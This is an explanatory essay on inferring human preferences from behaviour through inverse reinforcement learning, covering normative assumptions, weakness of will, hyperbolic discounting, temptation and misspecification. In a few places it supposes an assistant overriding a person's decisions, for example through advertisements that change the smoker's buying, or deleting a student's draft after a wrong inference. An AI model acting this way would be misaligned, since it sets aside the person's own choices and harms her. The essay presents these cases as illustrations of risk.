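Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, or beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Two examples are that people usually avoid pain and that drunk people make worse choices than sober ones.

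Researchers already make such assumptions, often without drawing attention to them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that estimates preferences from choices over time. The two fields have closely related models that both use the formula for noisy rationality. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best action, and her behaviour looks random only because the economist can't see everything she sees.

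Under noisy rationality, the three days when the smoker did not buy were slips. On the economists' reading, not buying was the better choice on those days because of something unobserved, perhaps a sore throat. The two readings fit the data equally well, but only the first implies that she made mistakes.

Assuming that people choose near-rationally can work very well where they are good at getting what they want. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Drivers make mistakes too, but few regularly take a route they wish they could give up.

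A wrong assumption becomes more dangerous once the assistant can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose it can show the smoker advertisements that make her buy twice as many cigarettes. Her full policy, which includes what she does after seeing the advertisements, fits two explanations. She may still be rational and have always valued buying more after seeing them, or the advertisements may have overridden what she wants.

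Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant might choose to override her even if it thinks the first explanation very unlikely, because it can pick whichever new behaviour scores highest. Even an assistant that knew her true rewards could have reason to override her. If she acts less than rationally, taking over her decisions could score better by those rewards than leaving her alone. They note that their model cannot yet represent a person's right to decide for herself.

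### What looking inside adds

Two people can reach the same action by different steps. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, counting the shared cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, giving up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

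Perhaps she wants money. She works out the odds from the cards, concludes that she will probably win, and calls. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She judges from his confidence that he has the two tens, concludes that she will probably lose, and calls. Her reward functions in the two stories are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but she acts rationally in both, given her estimate of what Bob holds.

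A learner that could see her decision procedure could tell the two stories apart. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. The impossibility result covers learners that see only the policy, so a learner that can also read the procedure has extra evidence.

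That evidence is useful only if the learner knows what the parts of the procedure mean. A programmer might have given the name "chance of winning" to a variable that stores the chance of losing. Code that seemed to describe someone trying to win money would then describe someone who calls when she expects to lose. Brains have no variable names, so even if researchers found a pattern of brain activity that rises when Alice gets better cards, they would still have to decide whether it represents her expectation of winning or her pleasure at the thought of it.

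In the discussion under his post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes a way to use brain data. People build mental models of situations and label some outcomes as better or worse. He suggests treating these labelled models as the raw material of preferences. He calls the step from the labels to what the person really prefers a normative assumption.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the learner would also have to know which models and labels are the person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob would like, her brain models his preferences, and a learner could mistake those preferences for her own. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods are not good enough for this and are not improving very quickly. Armstrong conceded that reading values from brains is mostly science fiction for now.

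### People seem to manage

One natural reply to the whole argument is that people solve this problem every day. To find out whether Alice was after money or Bob, her friends would watch how she responded when he flirted, or what she did after glimpsing his cards, and most of them would reach the same answer.

Armstrong agrees that they would, and attributes this to the assumptions they share. An Alice who wants love could behave in every situation exactly like one who wants money. Her friends never consider this because such a person would not fit their idea of a human being. The theorem applies to her friends as much as to a machine, so they must be relying on something besides her behaviour.

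On this view, value learning is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers can extract the normative assumptions that people already use to understand one another, instead of having to derive the right ones from first principles. They could then apply these assumptions to anyone.

The commenter objected that the methods people use to interpret one another are as hard to identify from behaviour as their preferences. Armstrong accepted that identifying these methods is no easier, but did not think the problem was insoluble. The commenter also worried that people may agree and still be wrong, because they lack information or would change their minds on reflection. An AI that acted on their current judgements would then repeat the error.

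This reply works better in some cases than in others. People agree that being drunk impairs judgement and that anchoring is a bias. They disagree about some choices between gambles, and Armstrong and Mindermann use such disagreements as evidence for Conjecture 9. The smoker is an intermediate case, because some of her friends will think she has a problem and others will think she should be left alone. Shared assumptions would identify many ordinary mistakes, but they would give an assistant no clear answer in some of the cases where it most needs one.

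### How much has to be assumed?

Ruling out the three degenerate pairs would take only two bits of extra information, but many similar pairs would remain, such as one that is degenerate in all situations except a few hundred. Each of these has to be excluded in turn, and someone who excludes them all may end up specifying the right answer by hand.

A broader rule might be that people have simple values and are good at achieving them. A learner that followed this rule could mistake a means for an end. "She wants money" is a simple explanation that fits a good deal of behaviour, because people pursue money in very many situations, but most people want money for the sake of something else. The rule also goes wrong for the smoker if she is giving in to temptation, because it treats buying cigarettes as success in getting what she wants. In a more limited setting, where the learner has a fixed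 model of how people choose, Skalse and Abate found that adding prior knowledge about the true reward function left their analysis of ambiguity and faulty models largely unchanged.

Labelled examples are another way to supply the assumptions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on behaviour paired with the reward function behind it. The network learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without any model of how rewards produce behaviour. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the accuracy of this approach approaches the best the behaviour allows as the amount of data grows.

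They tested it on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In one experiment the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots trained by standard imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method also worked when the demonstrations consistently aimed at the wrong place, provided the network could learn to reverse the error.

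This result is compatible with the theorem, because the labels contain information that behaviour lacks. In a simulation, the experimenters write the reward functions, so they know them exactly. For people, the nearest equivalent is a task with an agreed goal, such as chess, where a researcher knows that the player wants to win and can study the player's mistakes. But the method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, and the mistakes people make at chess may reveal little about those they make when buying cigarettes. If the researchers instead label examples of smokers' behaviour, they have to decide beforehand which smokers want to smoke.

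### Speech, long records and experiments

The smoker has also told everyone that she wishes to quit, and she would deny that she wants nothing or wants to be ill. But talking is also behaviour, so a full policy already includes her answer to every question. The indifferent planner fits her denials as well as her purchases, since it simply outputs the words. Her statements become evidence of her values once the learner assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want. This normative assumption is reasonable and most people would accept it, but it needs exceptions for people who lie, flatter themselves or don't know what they want.

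Collecting more of the same kind of evidence does not remove the need for such an assumption. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for an archive of any length. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce archives with exactly the same probabilities, but the best action differs between them. Any method that uses only the archive is equally likely to choose a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The proof applies only when the archive provides no evidence about which world is the real one, and it does not establish how often that happens with real people.

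*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which behaviour does not reveal whether someone is making mistakes. A diner repeatedly chooses among several restaurants and learns from each meal. She recognises every good meal, but a fixed bias makes her mistake a bad meal for a good one 40% of the time. A restaurant that serves good meals on half of all nights therefore seems to her to do so on 70% of them. She behaves exactly like an unbiased diner with the same initial beliefs in a town where that restaurant really is good on 70% of nights and the other restaurants' rates are raised by the same rule. An observer who sees only where she eats can only guess which diner she is.

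An observer who can intervene can learn more from behaviour, at least about confirmation bias. A diner with this bias discounts bad meals at a restaurant she believes is good, and the surer she is, the more she discounts them. To test for the bias, the observer has a diner eat at her favourite restaurant several times in a row and makes every meal bad. An unbiased diner then goes elsewhere, while a biased one returns. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the diner starts out confident enough in the restaurant, the observer can tell the two apart with an arbitrarily small chance of error after a finite number of bad meals. They leave open whether passive observation could also detect confirmation bias.

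The test doesn't work for every bias. A diner who misses some good meals but recognises all the bad ones reacts to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner with the same beliefs would. The test also compares only two explanations, and both assume that the diner wants good food. Someone who keeps going back out of loyalty to the owner would look like a diner with confirmation bias, so the observer would record her loyalty as a mistake.

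## Can weakness of will be modelled, so that lapses are not read as values?

Weakness of will is one of the mistakes a learner might allow for, but philosophers have long argued about whether it is even possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the best-known modern version of the puzzle, from a 1970 paper by Donald Davidson. On his definition, the smoker is weak-willed if she buys the packet intentionally, believes she could walk past instead, and judges that walking past would be better, all things considered. Davidson was certain that people do this, yet he also found two principles plausible:

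- If she wants to walk past more than she wants to buy, and believes she is free to do either, then she walks past if she does either intentionally.
- If she judges that it would be better to walk past, then she wants to walk past more.

Together these imply that someone who judges it better to walk past, and believes she is free to, never intentionally buys.

Davidson's solution was to treat the weak-willed person's judgement as conditional. A detective can see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, the smoker can see that her reasons, taken together, favour quitting without concluding that quitting is better. When she smokes anyway, she acts against the balance of her reasons, which is irrational but doesn't contradict either principle.

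Many philosophers think Davidson's view leaves out real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says outright that it would be best to abstain, but carries on drinking. On Davidson's view, Sam cannot have fully reached that conclusion.

### Why equating choice with preference brings the puzzle back

A theory that defines preference by choice makes Davidson's first principle true by definition, since whatever someone freely does counts as what she wanted more. If the theory also treats her preferences as her view of what is better, she can never act against that view.

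The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this result for moral judgements. He held that a person's choices show what principles he really believes in, so anyone who seems to act against his own judgement is either unable to do otherwise or doesn't really hold it. The smoker would then be either unable to resist buying cigarettes or merely repeating what other people say about smoking. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a diner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He may be acting against his principles, but he stays calm and in control of himself.

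An economist can avoid Hare's conclusion by dropping the second principle and treating a preference ordering as a record of what people want most at the moment of choice. This makes weak-willed action possible, but the assistant no longer has any reason to think that the smoker's top-ranked option is the one she judges best.

To avoid reading lapses as values, a learner needs to represent how good a person thinks an option is separately from how strongly it attracts her when she chooses. One reason these can differ, the philosopher Alfred Mele suggests, is that rewards that seem close can influence her more than the value she gives them on reflection would justify.

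### Discounting and changes of mind

The models that economists and IRL researchers share, as Rawat and Rust describe them, use a constant discount factor for each step of delay, like the γ introduced earlier. This is called exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away has a weight of

1 / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means that the weight falls faster. With k set to 1, someone who can have $100 or wait one more day for $110 values the two options as follows:

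| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 |
| In 30 days | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 |

She takes the $100 if it is available today, but a month ahead she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, she faces the choice in the first row and changes her mind. Any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

An exponential discounter never reverses her preferences in this way, because waiting one more day reduces the value by the same proportion whenever the wait begins. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) notes that exponential discounting is the only kind that always avoids such reversals. People do show them in experiments. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord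 and Iskhakov, 2025) cites a classic example from Richard Thaler, in which people who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

A reversal like this isn't strictly what Davidson described. Sam thinks it best to abstain even while he is drinking, whereas the hyperbolic discounter prefers the $100 at the moment she takes it. The encyclopedia counts conflict with an earlier judgement as a change of mind. Hyperbolic discounting represents Davidson's case only if the learner also assumes that the discounter's undiscounted rewards, or the plans she made in advance, still express what she judges best.

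### Foreseeing a lapse

The behaviour of hyperbolic discounters depends on whether they foresee their changes of mind. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a woman can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one period later for −16, and enjoy the benefits one period after that for 30. Instead of buying or exercising, she can go home for a reward of 0. With the discount parameter k set to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers going home.

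A naive agent assumes she will keep to her present plan, so she buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would not use the membership, so she never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting, but a learner that assumes exponential discounting could easily infer that they want different things.

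### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built models of naive and sophisticated agents into a preference learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). One of their examples of the problem is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

In their own, simpler test case, people walk through a grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but the route passes a donut shop and she goes in. Her walk makes little sense if she simply prefers one kind of lunch. If she wanted a donut, she could have gone to an identical shop slightly closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth, who has similar preferences, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop.

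The learner treats both women as noisily rational, with C as the probability of taking action a in situation s:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; s, d)).

Here α plays the role that β played earlier, and d is the delay before she acts. The expected utility EU adds the discounted utility of the action to everything she expects to follow from it:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(a′; s′, d + 1),

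where s′ is the situation she will be in next and a′ is what she expects to do there. The definition is recursive, because working out the value of one step requires a prediction of the next.

Alice, who is naive, predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as though she will see her options at the shop door the same way she does now. Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts it using a delay of 0, because the shop will be right in front of her. Both use a delay of 0 when they act.

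Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, which allows a meal to be enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the cafe is worth 4 each time. With k at 1 and hardly any noise, the values are:

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the shop door |
|---|---|---|---|
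| Cafe by the short route | 4 | 4/5 + 4/6 = 1.47 | 4/2 + 4/3 = 3.33 |
| Donut shop on that route | 3 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 | 10 − 10/2 = 5 |
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | |
| Cafe by the long route | 6 | 4/7 + 4/8 = 1.07 | |

Alice heads for the cafe by the short route because that option has the highest value. At the shop door, a donut is worth more to her than the cafe, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end with her eating a donut, which is worth only 0.50 from where she stands. The long route is the best option she can expect to carry out.

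The learner infers preferences by running this process in reverse. It considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of agent. The type determines whether she discounts at all and whether she is naive or sophisticated. The learner calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each combination. Using these likelihoods, it updates its initial probabilities, which treat all values within a fixed range as equally likely.

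The learner infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could have resisted a donut at the shop door. The utility inferred from Beth's walk also depends on how much she discounts. She would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop if she cared little for the cafe, and she could have walked safely past the donuts if she cared about the cafe a great deal and discounted only a little.

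The learner also allows for false beliefs. Suppose Beth's long route takes her past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner raises its estimate of how much she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them.

False beliefs can also fade as someone gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person still learning how to get what she wants. It proves that some methods recover her reward function with guaranteed accuracy, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

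### Comparing the learner with people

Alice and Beth are invented and can't be asked what they wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with those of people who saw the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks suggesting that she preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. People who saw Alice's walk rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and to simply preferring donuts or a long walk.

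In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without this background information. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One suggested that the walker did not know about the nearer donut shop, and another that he had been heading for noodles. For both walks, the learner's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as people's. It gave temptation a lower score because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities. So temptation is a natural explanation when the walker is known to prefer the cafe, but a single unexplained walk provides little evidence for it.

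The third experiment tested whether temptation can outweigh a simple count of choices. Fifty people saw a walker go twice to the donut shop and once to the cafe, by Beth's long route. A learner that left out time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The learner that included naive and sophisticated agents assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, and this probability rose when the learner started with a lower probability of very erratic behaviour. Most of the people (54%) also said she preferred the cafe.

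That is only 27 people out of 50. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is already wide enough to include an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The result is reasonable evidence that many people do not simply count choices, but it does not show that most people would side with the cafe.

People can also agree and still be wrong. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for future work.

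The smoker may not fit this picture of temptation well. According to the encyclopedia, Edmund Henden argues that addiction is unlike giving in to temptation, since addicts often act from habit and may continue even when the drug gives them no pleasure. If the smoker no longer enjoys cigarettes, a learner that explains her purchases by a large immediate reward infers a pleasure she doesn't feel.

### What precommitment reveals

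The smoker could ask the assistant to refuse all her cigarette orders for a month. If she always acted on a single ordering of outcomes, the request would be pointless. An extra option could never make her worse off, because she could ignore it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who chooses a menu in the morning, by picking a restaurant, and chooses a meal from it at lunchtime. Each meal x has a commitment utility u(x), which is its value to her when it is the only thing on the menu, and a temptation utility v(x), which measures how strong her urge for it is at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

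U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

At lunchtime she chooses the meal with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the temptation utility of the most tempting meal minus that of the meal she chooses.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 4.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu | Meal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | Salad |
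| Cake only | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cake |
| Salad and cake | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cake |

In the morning she strictly prefers the restaurant that serves only salad. If she ends up at the one that serves both, she eats the cake. If the cake were less tempting, with v = 2, she would choose the salad from the full menu, but that menu would be worth only 5 − 2 = 3. She would still prefer the salad-only restaurant, because she would have nothing to resist there.

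Her final choices always maximise the same sum, u + v, so they satisfy the weak axiom and fit a complete and transitive ordering with cake above salad. An observer who saw only her lunches would think she was content to eat cake. The observer would also have to see her choose the restaurant to learn that she ranks salad above cake when she can avoid the temptation.

This model is closer to Davidson's puzzle than hyperbolic discounting is, because the woman doesn't change her mind between morning and lunchtime. She eats the cake even though its commitment utility is lower than the salad's.

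Gul and Pesendorfer also keep a single ordering, but it ranks menus instead of meals. They assume her ranking of menus is complete and transitive and meets versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity and independence conditions. They add Set Betweenness, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu combining the two ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the formula above represents her choices of menu. Those choices also determine u and v, up to a shared unit and separate zero points, unless the two functions are opposites or so closely related that one adds nothing. The menus have to include lotteries, as in the holiday example.

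Set Betweenness rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Someone might resist one dessert easily but find it exhausting to resist a table full of them, so that two menus combined are worse for her than either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases but exclude them to stay close to the standard theory.

If the smoker asks for the month's ban, she gives the assistant evidence that it can't get from her purchases. Someone who simply prefers smoking would have no reason to ask. But she might have asked to please her partner or to save money for a holiday, so the assistant would have to rule out other motives.

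If she doesn't ask for a restriction, the assistant learns much less. A naive agent never asks, because she doesn't expect to give in. Even a sophisticated agent may not want a restriction. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study people who must finish a task by a deadline, where the effort it takes varies randomly from day to day. They prove that if this effort follows the same distribution every day, even a person with a strong taste for immediate rewards never wants an earlier deadline, because a later one gives her more chances of an easy day.

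### What unlimited data would leave open

A learner could try to estimate temptation from ordinary choices alone. Economists often do this with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, which combines an exponential discount factor with a present-bias factor that lowers the value of any reward that isn't immediate. A present-bias factor of 1 means no bias, and 0.7 means that any delay reduces a reward's value by an extra 30%.

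Abbring and colleagues prove that choices alone cannot determine either factor. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often a sophisticated person takes each action in each situation, and how her actions change the situation. Once the analyst sets the utility of one action to zero, exactly one utility function reproduces those frequencies for any given pair of factors. So the smoker's purchases would fit severe present bias with one set of utilities and no bias with another.

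Extra assumptions can narrow this down. For example, the analyst might assume that an announced tax rise changes what the smoker expects from buying cigarettes next month but not what she gets from buying them today. Two such assumptions usually leave only a finite number of pairs. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives assumptions under which a sophisticated agent's choices determine a single value.

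Abbring and colleagues find that the present-bias factor and the discount factor are hard to separate in practice. The product of the two is easy to estimate precisely, but a low present-bias factor with a high discount factor predicts nearly the same choices as the reverse. They suggest looking instead at whether people are willing to restrict their own future options, which they believe no one had yet used formally to identify models of this kind.

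Heidhues and Strack find a similar problem with procrastination. Someone who files her tax return at the last minute may be giving in to temptation each day or sensibly waiting for a free evening. They prove that if the chance of finishing rises towards the deadline, the data fit any present-bias factor and any discount factor, provided the person is either sophisticated or fully naive.

They also simulated someone with no present bias, and gave an analyst the correct average and spread of her daily costs and her correct long-run discount factor. The analyst's only mistake was the shape of the cost distribution, such as assuming a bell curve when every cost within a range was equally likely. The estimated present-bias factor ranged from 0.561 to 0.819, depending on the shape assumed. Some of these models fitted so closely that the analyst would have had trouble noticing the error. An assistant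 that made the same mistake would try to correct a present bias that the person did not have.

Better data helped in their example. If the analyst could also see how much she would pay each day to have someone else file the return immediately, 20 days of answers were enough to determine the present-bias factor, given the discount factor, but five days were not.

Skalse and Abate study what a learner could infer about a person's reward function if it already knew how she discounts, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. They consider environments in which every sequence of actions ends after a limited number of steps. Even unlimited data from one such environment usually leaves the reward function too ambiguous for the learner to work out what she should do under a different kind of discounting.

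The gym example shows how this can happen. Below are the original rewards and a second set that produces exactly the same behaviour in a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. Going home still has a reward of 0.

| Step | Wants to get fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buy membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |

The first woman rates buying the membership 1 point higher than going home, because she plans to exercise. The second gives it the same rating because she likes having the membership, and she has no plan to use it. Once they have bought it, both rate exercising 1 point lower than going home. A noisy chooser's behaviour depends only on these gaps, so the first woman buys as often as the second and exercises as often too, and the learner can't tell them apart from their behaviour, however long it watches.

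Suppose an assistant plans for the two women without any discounting. For the first woman, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the assistant should get her to the gym. For the second, buying and going home is worth 1 and exercising reduces this to 0, so it should leave her alone. But the learner can't determine which of the two women the assistant is helping.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every reward function, in every environment where the person's actions can affect which situation she reaches next, unless the two kinds of discounting reduce a reward's value by the same proportion after a one-step delay. If they match at one step but differ at longer delays, the problem still arises in some environments. Skalse and Abate also show that, for naive and sophisticated agents, the rival reward functions are exactly those related by an adapted form of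 potential shaping. They have no exact description for resolute agents, although the first result covers them too.

These results apply to behaviour in a single environment. A learner could still tell the two women apart by observing them in a second environment, for instance by seeing whether each would buy a membership at a gym that was closed for the year.

### Why should the long-run view win?

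Even a learner that recovered all the rewards would have to choose which preferences to follow when a person's present and future preferences conflict. For example, a woman outside a gym wants to join and exercise, but once inside she wants to go home. Skalse and Abate note that without exponential discounting, there is no single answer to which policy is best.

Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted utility as what the person really prefers, but neither Alice nor Beth judges her options that way at any point on her walk. Under hyperbolic discounting, two rewards a few steps apart get nearly equal weight only when both are very far in the future. Undiscounted utility therefore compares Alice's lunch options as she would if she were choosing very far in advance. This removes the effect of having a donut in front of her, but it also ignores any good reason she might have for caring more about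 the present.

The argument for the long-run view is stronger when people make sacrifices to enforce it. If the smoker gives up money or convenience to keep cigarettes out of reach, the assistant isn't imposing its own idea of what is good for her. But she is also deciding for her later self, who will have to live through the craving and might give up just as much to undo the decision.

Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their approach with an older one, going back to Robert Strotz in 1955, that treats a person at different times as separate selves. On that approach, a change clearly benefits the person only if every self is better off, so taking away an option can never be a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she is clearly better off without the cake on the menu, because they measure her welfare by how she ranks menus in the morning. Someone who thought the lunchtime urge expressed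 what she really wanted could accept all their data and still reject that conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why more data would not settle the disagreement. The same behaviour could come from a woman whose long-run plans express her values and whose lapses are mistakes, or from one who values momentary pleasures and makes a mistake whenever she commits herself in advance. Choosing between these interpretations requires a normative assumption.

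That assumption can be wrong even when someone sincerely believes that her plan is best. The encyclopedia gives the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the subject, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. If she left on impulse, she would be acting against her better judgement but doing what she ought to do. For Arpaly, a person's best judgement "is just another belief" and can be mistaken.

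Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily would still be reasoning badly, because she would be ignoring her own conclusion about what she had most reason to do. That may be a fair criticism of Emily, but an assistant has to decide whether to help her leave. If it treated her impulse as a lapse, it would remind her of her plans and help her stay.

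## What happens when a learner has the wrong model of the person?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before it is due. She expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep trying to finish it, and still misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use a case like this to show how much a learner's conclusions depend on its assumptions about people. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work, as people usually do. But a learner that assumes only noisy rationality has no basis for favouring this over the opposite explanation, that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could then delete her draft so that she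 could write it again.

Nearly every learner described so far relies on a behavioural model, an account of how wants lead to actions. Misspecification is a mismatch between that account and how the person chooses. No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a small mismatch leads only to a small error about what the person wants.

### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions that turn rewards into policies. The learner believes that people choose according to f, but this person chooses according to g. If R* is her true reward function, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

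f(R_h) = g(R*).

The learner has unlimited data and finds a perfect fit, so nothing in the data shows that f is wrong. f is robust to the error if every R_h the learner could arrive at is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The stricter requires R_h and R* to rank all policies the same way, and the looser requires only that they have the same best policies.

| Learner's model | What the learner gets wrong | What it is still sure to get right |
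|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | How reliably she picks the better option (β) | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy rationality | The pattern of her errors, as long as she takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | The best policies |
| Perfect optimality | Anything about how she chooses | Neither |
| Either | Her discount factor, or what her actions lead to | Neither |

Errors about β are harmless because β only multiplies the values. Someone with a β of 1 who values two options at 4 and 2 behaves the same as someone with a β of 2 who values them at 2 and 1, and both rank the options the same way. The second row covers many kinds of human error, but not the smoker's if she is giving in to temptation. In that case, she buys on most days while judging it better not to, so her most frequent action isn't her best one.

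An error about the discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose a woman regularly decides whether to have a dental check-up, which is unpleasant now and pays off one step later. Skipping it is worth 0. Her true rewards are −8 for the check-up and 10 for the later benefit, and her discount factor is 0.9, so going is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. With β at 1, she goes about 73% of the time. A learner that knows all this except the two rewards can't work them out separately, but every pair that fits her behaviour makes going worth 1 to her. If it believes that her discount factor is 0.95, it accepts any pair that is worth 1 at 0.95:

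| | Reward for the check-up | Reward one step later | Worth at 0.95 | Worth at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −8 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One pair that fits | −8.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Another pair that fits | −37 | 40 | 1 | −1 |

Under the last pair of rewards, someone with her discount factor would do better to skip the check-up, when in fact she does better to go. A more accurate estimate of the discount factor doesn't rule out such errors. If the learner believes it is 0.901, rewards of −1,801 and 2,000 fit her behaviour, but at her actual discount factor they make going worth −1.

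In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to similar policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that the rankings are unrelated. For all the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

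The same holds for errors about what actions lead to. In the earlier example of a bus that is late half the time, the passenger catches it equally often whether she is rewarded for arriving on time or for arriving late. A learner that assumes the bus is always punctual infers in both cases that she values arriving on time, although in the second case she is not rewarded for doing so.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shop had run out of nicotine patches but the learner thinks they were on the shelf, it will infer that the smoker turned them down. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

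All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but a sensible learner might never choose it, since few people would assign −1,801 to a visit to the dentist. Restricting the possible reward functions can also remove the problem. If only a single event carries reward, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the restricted set must include the true reward function, and nobody can check that from behaviour alone. A wrong discount factor also does little harm while an assistant plans with that same factor in the same environment, because the assistant will then favour the actions the person takes most often. The inferred rewards become a problem when someone corrects the factor or uses them in a different environment.

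### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

If nobody can list people's biases in advance, a learner might try to discover them from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, using simulated people whose biases were known. Some were tempted by nearby rewards and either gave in or, if they foresaw the temptation, took a longer route to avoid it. Others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and some planned only a few steps ahead.

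Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner instead of a fixed formula for how people choose. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. The same procedure can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards when the planner is known.

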